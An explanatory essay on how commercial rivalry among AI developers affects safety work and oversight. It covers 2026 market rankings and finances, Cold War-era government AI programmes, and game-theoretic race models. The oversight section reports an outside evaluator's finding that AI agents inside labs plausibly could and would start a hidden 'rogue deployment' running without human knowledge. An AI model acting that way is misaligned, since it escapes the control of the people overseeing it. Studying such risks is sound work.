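# How commercial competition among AI developers affects safety and oversight

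## Who competes, for what, and what safety and oversight consist of

A handful of private companies, known in the field as frontier developers or labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compete for customers, capital and staff. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, by contrast, governments often set the goals of large AI programmes, funded them and divided the work among participants. Economists, AI researchers and the companies' own employees have argued for about a decade over how competition between private companies affects safety. Testing a system properly takes time, during which a rival may release first. But companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, because a product that does visible harm can lead to lost customers, lawsuits and attention from regulators.

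### The market in December 2026

Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models) and Google (Gemini) have the strongest publicly available models, and their ranking changes from month to month. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines results in coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score. On October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's best model with 50. Three weeks later, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 led, followed by an OpenAI model and then a Google model with 60 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

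Who is ahead also depends on the test. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the index of the research group Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and rated Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 roughly level with GPT-6 Astra in coding. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's newest model first on tasks from commercially valuable fields, but found it poor at software engineering.

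AI developers release new models quickly. Between early September and mid-November, OpenAI moved from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1 and then to GPT-6.2. With GPT-6.2, it cut the price of its top model by 20 percent and introduced a cheaper model that matched its September flagship at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

The makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trail these companies. The best of these developers are Chinese. In October their top model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, twelve points behind the leader, though its weights had not yet been released. The gap had been three points on the previous version of the index. Most of the new version consists of tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily tune a model to, so the older figure may have understated the gap. Open models still put pressure on the leaders. *The trillion-dollar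 AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) notes that frontier labs have to keep customers from moving to open-weight providers, whose models can be cheaper to run.

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic had 55 percent of business spending on direct access to language models, nearly twice OpenAI's share, while OpenAI kept its lead among consumers. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue had been under $4.6 billion, with an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The $518 billion is what Anthropic had committed to pay for computing power over the next decade, most of it due whether or not the company uses the capacity. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files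 Its S-1* (2026), put the figure at roughly $800 billion based on the fuller filing a month later. For a company with such large commitments, it would be expensive to stop selling, or fall a generation behind, for half a year.

Outside investors cover part of the risk. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised about $93.5 billion, and CBS News called it the largest such offering in history (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A parallel private sale raised some $26 billion more from chip and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, which sells a competing model. OpenAI expects to list in 2027 at the earliest and is reportedly seeking another $30 billion privately in the meantime (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for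 its IPO*). Primack attributes the fundraising to spending that is outpacing revenue. Anthropic needs the money more for future bills than for present losses. According to Mowshowitz, it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026.

### What a lead is worth

A first-mover advantage is the extra profit or market position a company gains by arriving before its rivals. The smaller this advantage is in AI, the less reason developers have to cut corners to come first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then researchers at OpenAI, list its usual sources. An early company can keep its methods secret or patent them, secure scarce chips, data and talent, and win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch.

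AI may add its own pressures toward market concentration. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a data loop, in which more users produce more prompts and corrections, which improve the model and attract more users. It also describes an intelligence loop, in which a lab with better internal models can use them to build the next model faster. And because the cost of frontier models rises so steeply, a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer companies. There is now evidence of the intelligence loop in practice. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. Mowshowitz interprets closing this loop as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that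 it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

There are good reasons to doubt that leads last. A latecomer can copy the front-runner's research, see what customers want and wait for regulators to settle the rules, and Askell and colleagues concede that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Choi and colleagues cite work suggesting that data loops are weak where rivals can get similar data or where learning soon levels off. Events in 2026 also suggest that leads are temporary, at least for models on public sale. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to a period when its models were weaker relative to others, so customers evidently can switch. It is harder to judge from outside whether AI-assisted research will let one lab pull away, since the models that matter most for it may be unreleased.

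Askell and colleagues point out that even when competition has no end point, companies may be under pressure to keep advancing to stay ahead, especially when the gaps between them are small, whereas a company with a wide lead has less to gain from trading safety for speed. By that reasoning, the closeness of the late-2026 rankings is itself a cause for concern.

### What safety work consists of, and what it costs

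Askell and colleagues take responsible development to mean testing systems as they are built, assessing their social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. In today's labs, this work takes roughly the following forms.

| Kind of work | What it involves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Trying to make a model do dangerous things, and measuring how much it could help with, say, a cyberattack | Calendar time, since some tests must wait for a nearly finished model; computing power |
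| Safeguards | Training a model to refuse certain requests; filters; limits on who may use it | Revenue from uses the company turns away; computing power |
| Alignment research | Finding ways to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and to notice when they do not | Researchers and computing power that could have gone into capability |
| Security | Protecting models from theft and the company's systems from attackers | Money; slower work for staff |
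| Outside review | Letting independent assessors examine models and internal information | Time; the risk of exposing secrets or bad news |

Companies publish much of this in two kinds of document. A safety policy states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

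Restricting how customers use a model can lose a developer revenue. Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have been broad enough to cover mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Nolan reports, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or stay away.

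Some safety work also improves the product, though. For example, some alignment research helps to produce models that do what their users intended. Askell and colleagues need to assume only that a dollar spent on safety speeds up development less than a dollar spent elsewhere.

### Who checks the companies

Oversight inside a company starts with its board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and choose a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads this arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which looks to him like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety.

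Outside assessors have no such ties, but they need the company to grant them access. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also drew on the models' unedited written reasoning and on private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main finding, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. So outside review can produce unwelcome findings even when the company controls access. Its independence is still disputed, and Mills reports concerns about close ties between evaluators and the industry and about a common pool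 of funders. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab, would see more but would probably face the same doubts about their independence.

Only the state can compel developers to act, by setting rules, demanding information, and letting injured people sue. Some of this compulsion comes from laws that have nothing to do with AI. For example, companies that sell shares in the United States must describe their risks to investors, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus do so. The securities regulator does not judge whether those risks are acceptable. A regulator that did would need to understand the systems, and Askell and colleagues expected a poorly informed one to be either too strict or too lax. Governments are also customers with their own interests, as the Anthropic dispute shows. A federal district court largely sided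 with the company in August 2026, but an appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation a month later.

Governments also compete with one another, which poses a different problem from competition among firms. A national law can bind every lab in the country at once, so no lab loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying it, but the law has much less power over labs abroad. Choi and colleagues note that governments may neglect risk management when they believe it would make them less competitive internationally. Askell and colleagues add that companies can relocate, which tempts countries to set laxer rules than their rivals. In a September 2026 post that Mills quotes, Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow the technology down.

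### How competition could change safety

Even a careful company has a reason to spend too little on safety when other people would bear much of the harm. Economists call such harm an externality. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that an AI disaster might be too large for a company or its insurer to cover. Anthropic now concedes in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover one.

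Rivalry can make this worse. Suppose one lab trims its testing to release sooner. Its competitors' prospects fall, so they trim too, and all end up in about the same competitive positions as before but with riskier products. This race to the bottom ends in an equilibrium, where no lab gains by changing course alone, even though each would prefer that all had been careful. Labs can also move researchers and chips from safety to capability, hide findings that would help a rival or alarm a customer, accept uses that a competitor would otherwise accept, or lobby against rules that would slow them down.

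Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive for the companies themselves. Where that happens, competition can improve safety. Business customers may choose the more reliable model, researchers may prefer to work for the more careful lab, and a company may copy a rival's safety practice to avoid looking worse. People in the field call this a race to the top. Slower companies can also learn from a front-runner's accidents, and Choi and colleagues show that firms may even wait too long hoping to do so. Much depends on whether buyers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Askell and colleagues doubted that they could, because few customers can inspect a neural network.

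### The missing comparison

The effects of competition are hard to isolate because no one can observe the same industry without it. The years in which competition grew fiercer also brought more capable models, far more money, new laws and closer public attention. If a lab tests its new model for less time than its last one, the reason may be a rival's release date, better automated tests, or long familiarity with a family of models.

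A lab can be careless even without competitors. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, a company with no competitors also releases too early if it would pay for only a small part of the damage, unless the benefits it cannot charge for are large enough to offset this. Blaming competition therefore requires evidence that the company would have behaved better alone.

Researchers therefore study substitutes: past government programmes, mathematical models, experiments with volunteers, and industries in which the number of competitors varies from place to place. These allow cleaner comparisons, but they are not today's AI labs. The labs' own conduct is directly relevant, but there is nothing to compare it with, although what the companies say about their motives can help a little. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if no other company did,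 but would limit how fast it progresses only if the rest of the industry did the same.

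## Government AI programmes from the 1960s to the 1990s compared with today's private labs

From the 1960s to the 1990s the US government funded most of the country's AI research, and in the 1980s Japan and Britain also ran large national programmes. The people in charge did not have to win customers or beat a rival to market, so these programmes give some idea of how AI develops under public planning. However, governments started the biggest ones partly because they feared losing to one another.

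### ARPA and its university centres

AI began with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 towards the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing. IBM was an early enthusiast, but around 1960 an internal report strongly opposed broad support for AI.

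The military took over as the main funder of AI research. In the 1950s military agencies had already supplied about 80 percent of federal research and development money, according to Communications of the ACM. In 1962 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) set up a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Most of the office's money went to a few universities, above all MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. At MIT, a project to let many people share one computer spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

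*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes an unusually informal funding system. The office had a handful of staff, often answered proposals within weeks, and asked for almost no account of how researchers spent the money. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, remembered the funding as "our money now to go do what we wanted with".

The drawback of this freedom was that a few institutions set the direction for the whole field, and researchers elsewhere had much less chance of support. Officials also tended to come from the institutions they funded. Licklider apparently reviewed MIT's largest proposal without outside advice, and later went back to MIT to run the project. Roland and Shiman found surprisingly little criticism of this, even from researchers outside the favoured institutions.

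ARPA also planned a network that would let the 17 centres it had under contract use one another's computers instead of each buying its own. Many of the researchers were unenthusiastic because they expected to lose time on their machines. ARPA addressed the objection by using separate small computers to handle the network traffic. The network became the ARPANET, which later grew into the internet.

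Research groups also competed within the planned programmes. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to computers that could understand continuous speech, and several groups built rival systems. HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon program, came closest to the target of recognising 1,000 words. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the systems, and some of the agency's managers decided that the effort had failed. DARPA dropped the planned second phase.

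When DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, it agreed on the tests with the researchers and held yearly evaluations on common tasks. Companies and universities from several countries took part, and they all quickly adopted whichever methods scored best. The National Research Council notes a complaint that this narrowed the range of ideas people tried. Still, the evaluations are a useful example of rivals competing on results while sharing what they learn.

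By the mid-1970s, the US Defense Department no longer funded AI research so freely. During the Vietnam War, Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the department to supporting research with a direct military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department kept to the policy. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, made his staff answer six questions about every proposal, including how they would measure success and what the milestones were. AI researchers therefore faced pressure to show results even though their funder had nothing to sell.

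### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan starting in 1982 to develop computers that could reason and hold a conversation. A new central institute, ICOT, ran the research with engineers on loan from Japanese electronics companies that otherwise competed with one another. The government spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million.

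ICOT focused on logic programming, in which a computer deduces answers from stated facts and rules, and on machines that could run many such deductions at once. Its working prototypes did not come close to human reasoning, and few people outside the project wanted specialised machines when ordinary computers were improving so fast. The ministry ended the main project in 1992 and offered the software free to anyone. *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, describes the original goals as quietly disappearing during the 1990s.

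The project had a large effect abroad well before anyone could judge its results. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, feared that Japanese companies would take American advances to market first. When he heard of the plan, he recalled, "I got on the horn and started screaming". He wrote to the heads of computer companies and lobbied the Defense Department's science advisers.

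Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in 1981, was calmer. He thought the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation and had chosen a technical path that posed no major threat to the United States. But he also saw that the project was an excellent argument for more funding. In a September 1982 proposal, DARPA warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". Officials can evidently use a foreign race to argue for funding without believing they are losing it, so their warnings are weak evidence of how close a race is.

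### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wrote that proposal. He thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and he wanted to fund all three without promising particular products. Cooper wanted military uses that he could explain to Congress, and dates for checking progress. Kahn thought this was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out.

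The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), largely followed Cooper's wishes. It centred on a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy's aircraft carrier groups manage a battle. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. By Roland and Shiman's count, it spent an extra $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993.

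DARPA's plan set many targets with deadlines. By 1988, computers were to understand paragraph-length intelligence reports about air threats. By 1993, they were to help several users at once to plan from a continuous stream of text. DARPA also wanted a signal processor that could perform a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade, a speed that an ordinary phone now exceeds.

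DARPA planned for universities to supply much of the AI research, companies to build the military systems, and the two to design new computers together. It also planned contests where it did not know which approach would work. For general-purpose parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, it intended to fund six to eight prototypes, compare them on the same tests, and continue with two or three. About 60 percent of the programme's money went to industry, according to the National Research Council, and most of the main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

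DARPA offered participants a common network, access to chip factories, and 25 to 40 specialised AI computers a year. It also wanted common standards so that one team's vision software could work with another's navigation software. But it promised to protect companies' trade secrets and patent rights, because it hoped they would turn the research into products.

Roland and Shiman credit the programme with some remarkable technical successes, but conclude that DARPA failed to connect the parts into the thinking machine it had promised. The National Research Council adds that contractors had trouble meeting the most prominent milestones, either because the AI was not good enough or because they could not fit it into larger systems. The programme's money did expand the field, and total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, with much of the increase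 going to applied work.

Politics shaped the programme's end as well as its beginning. In 1985 Congress passed a deficit-reduction law that disrupted the programme, and *AI winter* dates the cancellation of its new AI spending to 1988. DARPA's managers dropped the weaker parts and continued the stronger ones under the name "high performance computing". Problems such as weather prediction replaced machine intelligence as the focus.

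In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern leans towards the view that DARPA's plan was too early rather than bad, because some of the obstacles may have been insurmountable in the 1980s. Another reviewer, Bowen, points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with virtually no financial support, and wonders what DARPA might have achieved by backing networks instead of AI. DARPA could coordinate many teams, but it still had to guess which goals were achievable.

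### Alvey, MCC and the National Cooperative Research Act

Britain launched the Alvey Programme (1983–88) in response to Japan's programme. It cost about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. Companies and universities formed joint teams to work on chips, software engineering, AI systems built on expert knowledge, and better ways for people to use computers. Companies were meant to share early research and compete later on products. The programme created many new partnerships, but it did not reverse the decline of Britain's computer industry, and the government did not fund a successor on the same scale.

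American companies tried something similar without the government. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called together eighteen industry leaders in Orlando, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings about Japan. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies. Roland and Shiman report that members invested $300 million over the next eight years. Many members had been wary of public money because of the red tape and interference that came with it.

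Each company paid $150,000 to join MCC, a fee that later rose to $1 million, and then chose which research programmes to support. Researchers from competing companies worked together on chip packaging, software, computer design and automated design tools. MCC owned the patents, and for three years it licensed them only to the companies that had paid for the programme that produced them.

IBM and AT&T turned down invitations to join. The writer Harvey Newquist, whom Roland and Shiman cite, believes they were "gun shy" after recent antitrust investigations by the Justice Department. At the time, a company that lost a private antitrust case could owe three times the damage it had done. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this to the actual damage for joint research ventures that registered with the government, and required courts to weigh a venture's benefits before ruling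 it illegal. By 1991, companies had registered more than 173 research consortia.

The Act reduced the legal risk for rivals that developed technology together. MCC's members collaborated to move faster and share costs. An agreement to hold back products would have raised quite different legal questions.

### What safety meant

The planners of Strategic Computing treated reliability mostly as a matter of military performance. DARPA wanted tests at a realistic scale, because a system that worked in the laboratory might behave differently in the field. Its eight considerations for choosing the programme's three applications included their military value, how hard they would push the technology, and whether all three armed services would benefit, but did not include the harm that a failure could do.

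DARPA's plan opened by describing how a computer-controlled radar had failed to track attacking aircraft in a recent conflict. The attackers learned to approach in groups of four and then split up in different directions. The radar aimed at the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. Programmers at home needed several days to write new software and get it to the front. DARPA took this as proof that the military needed computers that could adapt by themselves.

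Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) drew nearly the opposite lesson from failures of this kind. According to Finn and DuPont's *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020), CPSR began in 1981 among researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory who were worried about nuclear war. Three of its leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, attacked Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They argued that AI, like all software, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and that nobody should let it make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. Ornstein had worked with Kahn, one of the people he was criticising, on the technical proposal that won the contract to build the ARPANET.

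The two sides agreed that computers coped badly with surprises, but disagreed about whether AI would solve this problem or have it too. The critics were right about the AI of the time. Many companies that bought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, found them "brittle", to use AI pioneer John McCarthy's word. A small change in knowledge or working practice could make such a program useless.

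Many computer scientists, including some of CPSR's colleagues at Xerox, supported Strategic Computing and hoped it would transform their field for generations. Finn and DuPont also note that DARPA's managers had included the military applications to satisfy generals and Congress. If so, the immediate danger may have been smaller than it looked. But neither point is a reply to the objection about reliability.

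The stakes were highest in missile defence, where DARPA expected to rely almost completely on automated systems because people would be too slow. It conceded that the factors affecting those systems' decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. President Reagan had proposed such a defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in March 1983. It was separate from Strategic Computing, but Cooper linked the two in testimony to Congress. Critics pointed out that no one could test such a defence properly before a war.

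David Parnas, a computer scientist on a panel advising the missile programme, resigned in 1985 because he thought the programme's goals were impossible. He wrote of the panel's first meetings, "I could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone", and added that some speakers were delighted to have a problem with endless technical challenges. The public budget created a temptation to promise too much, even though there was no competition for customers.

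The military funded so much computer science that some members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) lost opportunities because of their views. Xerox was one of the places where researchers could avoid military funding, and its managers neither supported nor threatened the group's activism. A single dominant funder can make researchers less willing to criticise their own field, and in this case having a private alternative helped.

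### Pace, openness and safety practice compared

AI reached the public far more slowly under the government programmes than it does now. ARPA started its speech programme in 1971, and the first successful general dictation software for continuous speech went on sale in 1997. Its maker, Dragon Systems, built on work its founders had done in the ARPA programme at Carnegie Mellon. In 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 in about ten weeks.

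The arrival of a competitor, Dragon, seems to have decided when IBM released its software for continuous dictation. Dragon's founders had worked on speech recognition at IBM in the 1970s and left because they thought the company was too slow to sell simpler systems. IBM released its software in August 1997, after a crash programme and soon after Dragon launched its own. The research behind these products took decades, and DARPA paid for much of it.

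But public programmes were slow for reasons other than caution. Before joining DARPA, Cooper ran a NASA research centre, where he approved a new parallel computer in January 1977, within a week of hearing the idea. It took about a year to get the request for bids through the bureaucracy and almost another year to start the study phase. The machine arrived in May 1983, and none of the delay was for safety testing.

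DARPA's record on openness is mixed. It published its goals and deadlines years in advance, so anyone could see when it missed them, and its shared speech tests spread good methods quickly. Today's labs seem unlikely to give each other their best methods every year. Yet DARPA was much less open about how it ran the programme. It commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, then withdrew its support before they had finished. The director at the time reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one. The historians never got all the records DARPA had promised them, and people usually laughed when they asked for emails. They found better records in the garages and attics of former employees.

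Today's labs do far more of what they call safety work, including tests for dangerous abilities. This is not a reason to credit competition, because earlier software was too limited to need such tests. For example, there was no need to test whether a program that could barely recognise 1,000 words in a quiet room could help someone break into a computer network. In the 1980s CPSR wrote about the main danger of the time, which was what the military might connect the software to.

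The government programmes also had much less money. Strategic Computing's extra billion dollars had to last ten years, while Anthropic took in 17 times as much in one quarter of 2026, not adjusted for inflation. Even a commercial race could not have moved at today's speed with the computers of the 1980s.

Evidence from the period suggests that the technology was the main limit on progress in AI and that the choice between planning and competition mattered less. Private start-ups competed hard to sell expert systems and the expensive, specialised computers that ran them. Their customers ran into the same brittleness as the government programmes, and the market for the specialised computers collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. Japan, the United States and Britain organised their programmes quite differently, and none of them achieved machine intelligence either. The evidence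 from start-ups is limited because many of them depended on the boom that the US Strategic Computing programme had helped to create.

Secrecy makes the safety comparison even harder. Outsiders can examine a chatbot as soon as it goes on sale, but few could examine a military prototype. Historians may never have learned of accidents and near misses in military systems, so the scarcity of reported failures does not show that the government programmes were careful.

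## Models in which rivals trade safety for speed

The government programmes differed from today's labs in technology, money and secrecy as well as in how much they competed. In a mathematical model, a researcher can change the number of competitors and keep everything else the same. But the results depend on what the researcher assumes about the companies and the technology.

### A race between skill and caution

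Much of the later work builds on a model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which became a journal article in 2016, describes several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c minus s, finishes first.

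The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster for every team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

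Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the strongest team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up does better by overtaking if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can raise its safety as far as Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so the winner's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

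For example, with a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With e = 0.5, it chooses 0.6. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.3, but winning would then be worth just under 0.3 to it. It expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try.

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from an even spread between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than skipping precautions. With more teams, the best two tend to be closer together (the average gap is μ/(n + 1) for n teams), so the leader has less room to be careful. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

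| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk throughout the table. More teams can lower the risk, however, when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When the teams know one another's capabilities, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk about as much as reducing their number to two.

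The risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team has a reason to cut corners on safety if it knows that it is weak, or that it leads but a rival is close behind. Later modellers dispute whether information is generally harmful. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the case with no information fairly described AI research at the time, because groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to develop. Labs can now follow frequent public rankings of one another's released models, so the last column may describe the present better.

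The size of μ matters as much as the number of teams. With two teams, e = 1 and full information, the risk falls from 67 percent at μ = 1 to about 10 percent at μ = 10. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a team without rivals would choose complete safety because it has nothing to gain from hurrying, so all the danger in their model comes from competition. The model can help show what makes a race more dangerous, but not how much danger would remain without one.

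### More firms, and a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, if more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

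*Racing to the Precipice* suggests one reason why teams may take fewer precautions as the number of rivals grows. In its no-information case, a team's precautions matter only if it wins, which happens one time in n when n teams compete. As n grows, a small cut in safety therefore does less expected harm to the team but raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies keep racing even though the winner should expect a loss.

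An example with invented numbers shows how a company can rationally join a race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose AGI would be worth 10 to whichever of two companies builds it safely, and nothing to the other. There is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe, in which each company would lose 20 regardless of who caused it. The winner's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so both companies would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one of them will build it anyway, the other expects −8 from staying out and −5 from joining with an even chance of winning.

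Each company expects to lose 8 from a catastrophe whether or not it joins, so the danger has no effect on its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same result in a separate model of the AGI race. A penalty for the company at fault would affect the decision. In the example, a penalty of more than 15 would make it better to stay out, provided the company still existed and could pay.

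In an article from their school, UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda say that their model helps explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe, call for regulation and still invest billions. Rules that bind everyone would relieve each company of the pressure to keep up. This explanation is plausible, but the warnings are weak evidence that the industry has passed the critical number. A company might also welcome rules because they burden smaller competitors, or because it expects large profits and wants to avoid a scandal.

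The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of companies exceeds the critical number. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because each has a prize worth protecting and can put more into safety as well as capability. Above the critical number, extra resources increase the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of companies and then supporting those that remain, though she notes that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation.

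The researchers also see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed, because it would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more cautious. An additional competitor normally makes this race more dangerous, so the benefit depends on the project being slower and more careful. The government programmes of the 1980s give reason to doubt that it would be, because fear of a foreign lead helped to start the largest of them.

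### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

Choi and colleagues model the choice between releasing a product now and testing it for longer. Two companies each have an AI system that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each can release its system or test it privately. Release shows for certain whether the system is safe, and a company withdraws an unsafe one before the second period. Private tests may miss an unsafe system, but they never give false alarms. A company that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the customers when its rival enters the market.

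The two systems may also share flaws, since labs use similar methods. Choi and colleagues represent this with a correlation that ranges from 0, where the safety of one system is unrelated to the safety of the other, to 1, where both are safe or both are unsafe. When the correlation is high, a company can learn a lot about its own system's safety by watching what happens to its rival.

Their formulas produce opposite mistakes under different conditions. The table below uses a correlation of 1 and weights both periods equally. One unit of profit is what a company with no competitor earns from a safe system in one period. The liability for an unsafe system is also one unit, split between the companies if both release.

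| | Reliable tests, loyal customers | Weaker tests, mobile customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the systems are unsafe | 55% | 63% |
| Chance that a test finds a danger | 100% | 70% |
| Customers the earlier company keeps | 80% | 60% |
| Profit for each if both test first | 0.225 | 0.024 |
| Profit for each if both release early | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| Profit from releasing early alone | 0.260 | −0.038 |
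| Profit from testing while the rival releases | 0.090 | 0.148 |

Even with perfect tests, a company whose customers are loyal earns more by releasing early than by testing, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, the company earns 0.260 by releasing early and 0.225 by testing. If the rival releases early, the company earns 0.175 by releasing early and 0.090 by testing. The result is a race to the bottom in which both companies release untested systems and earn 0.175 each, although each would earn 0.225 if both tested.

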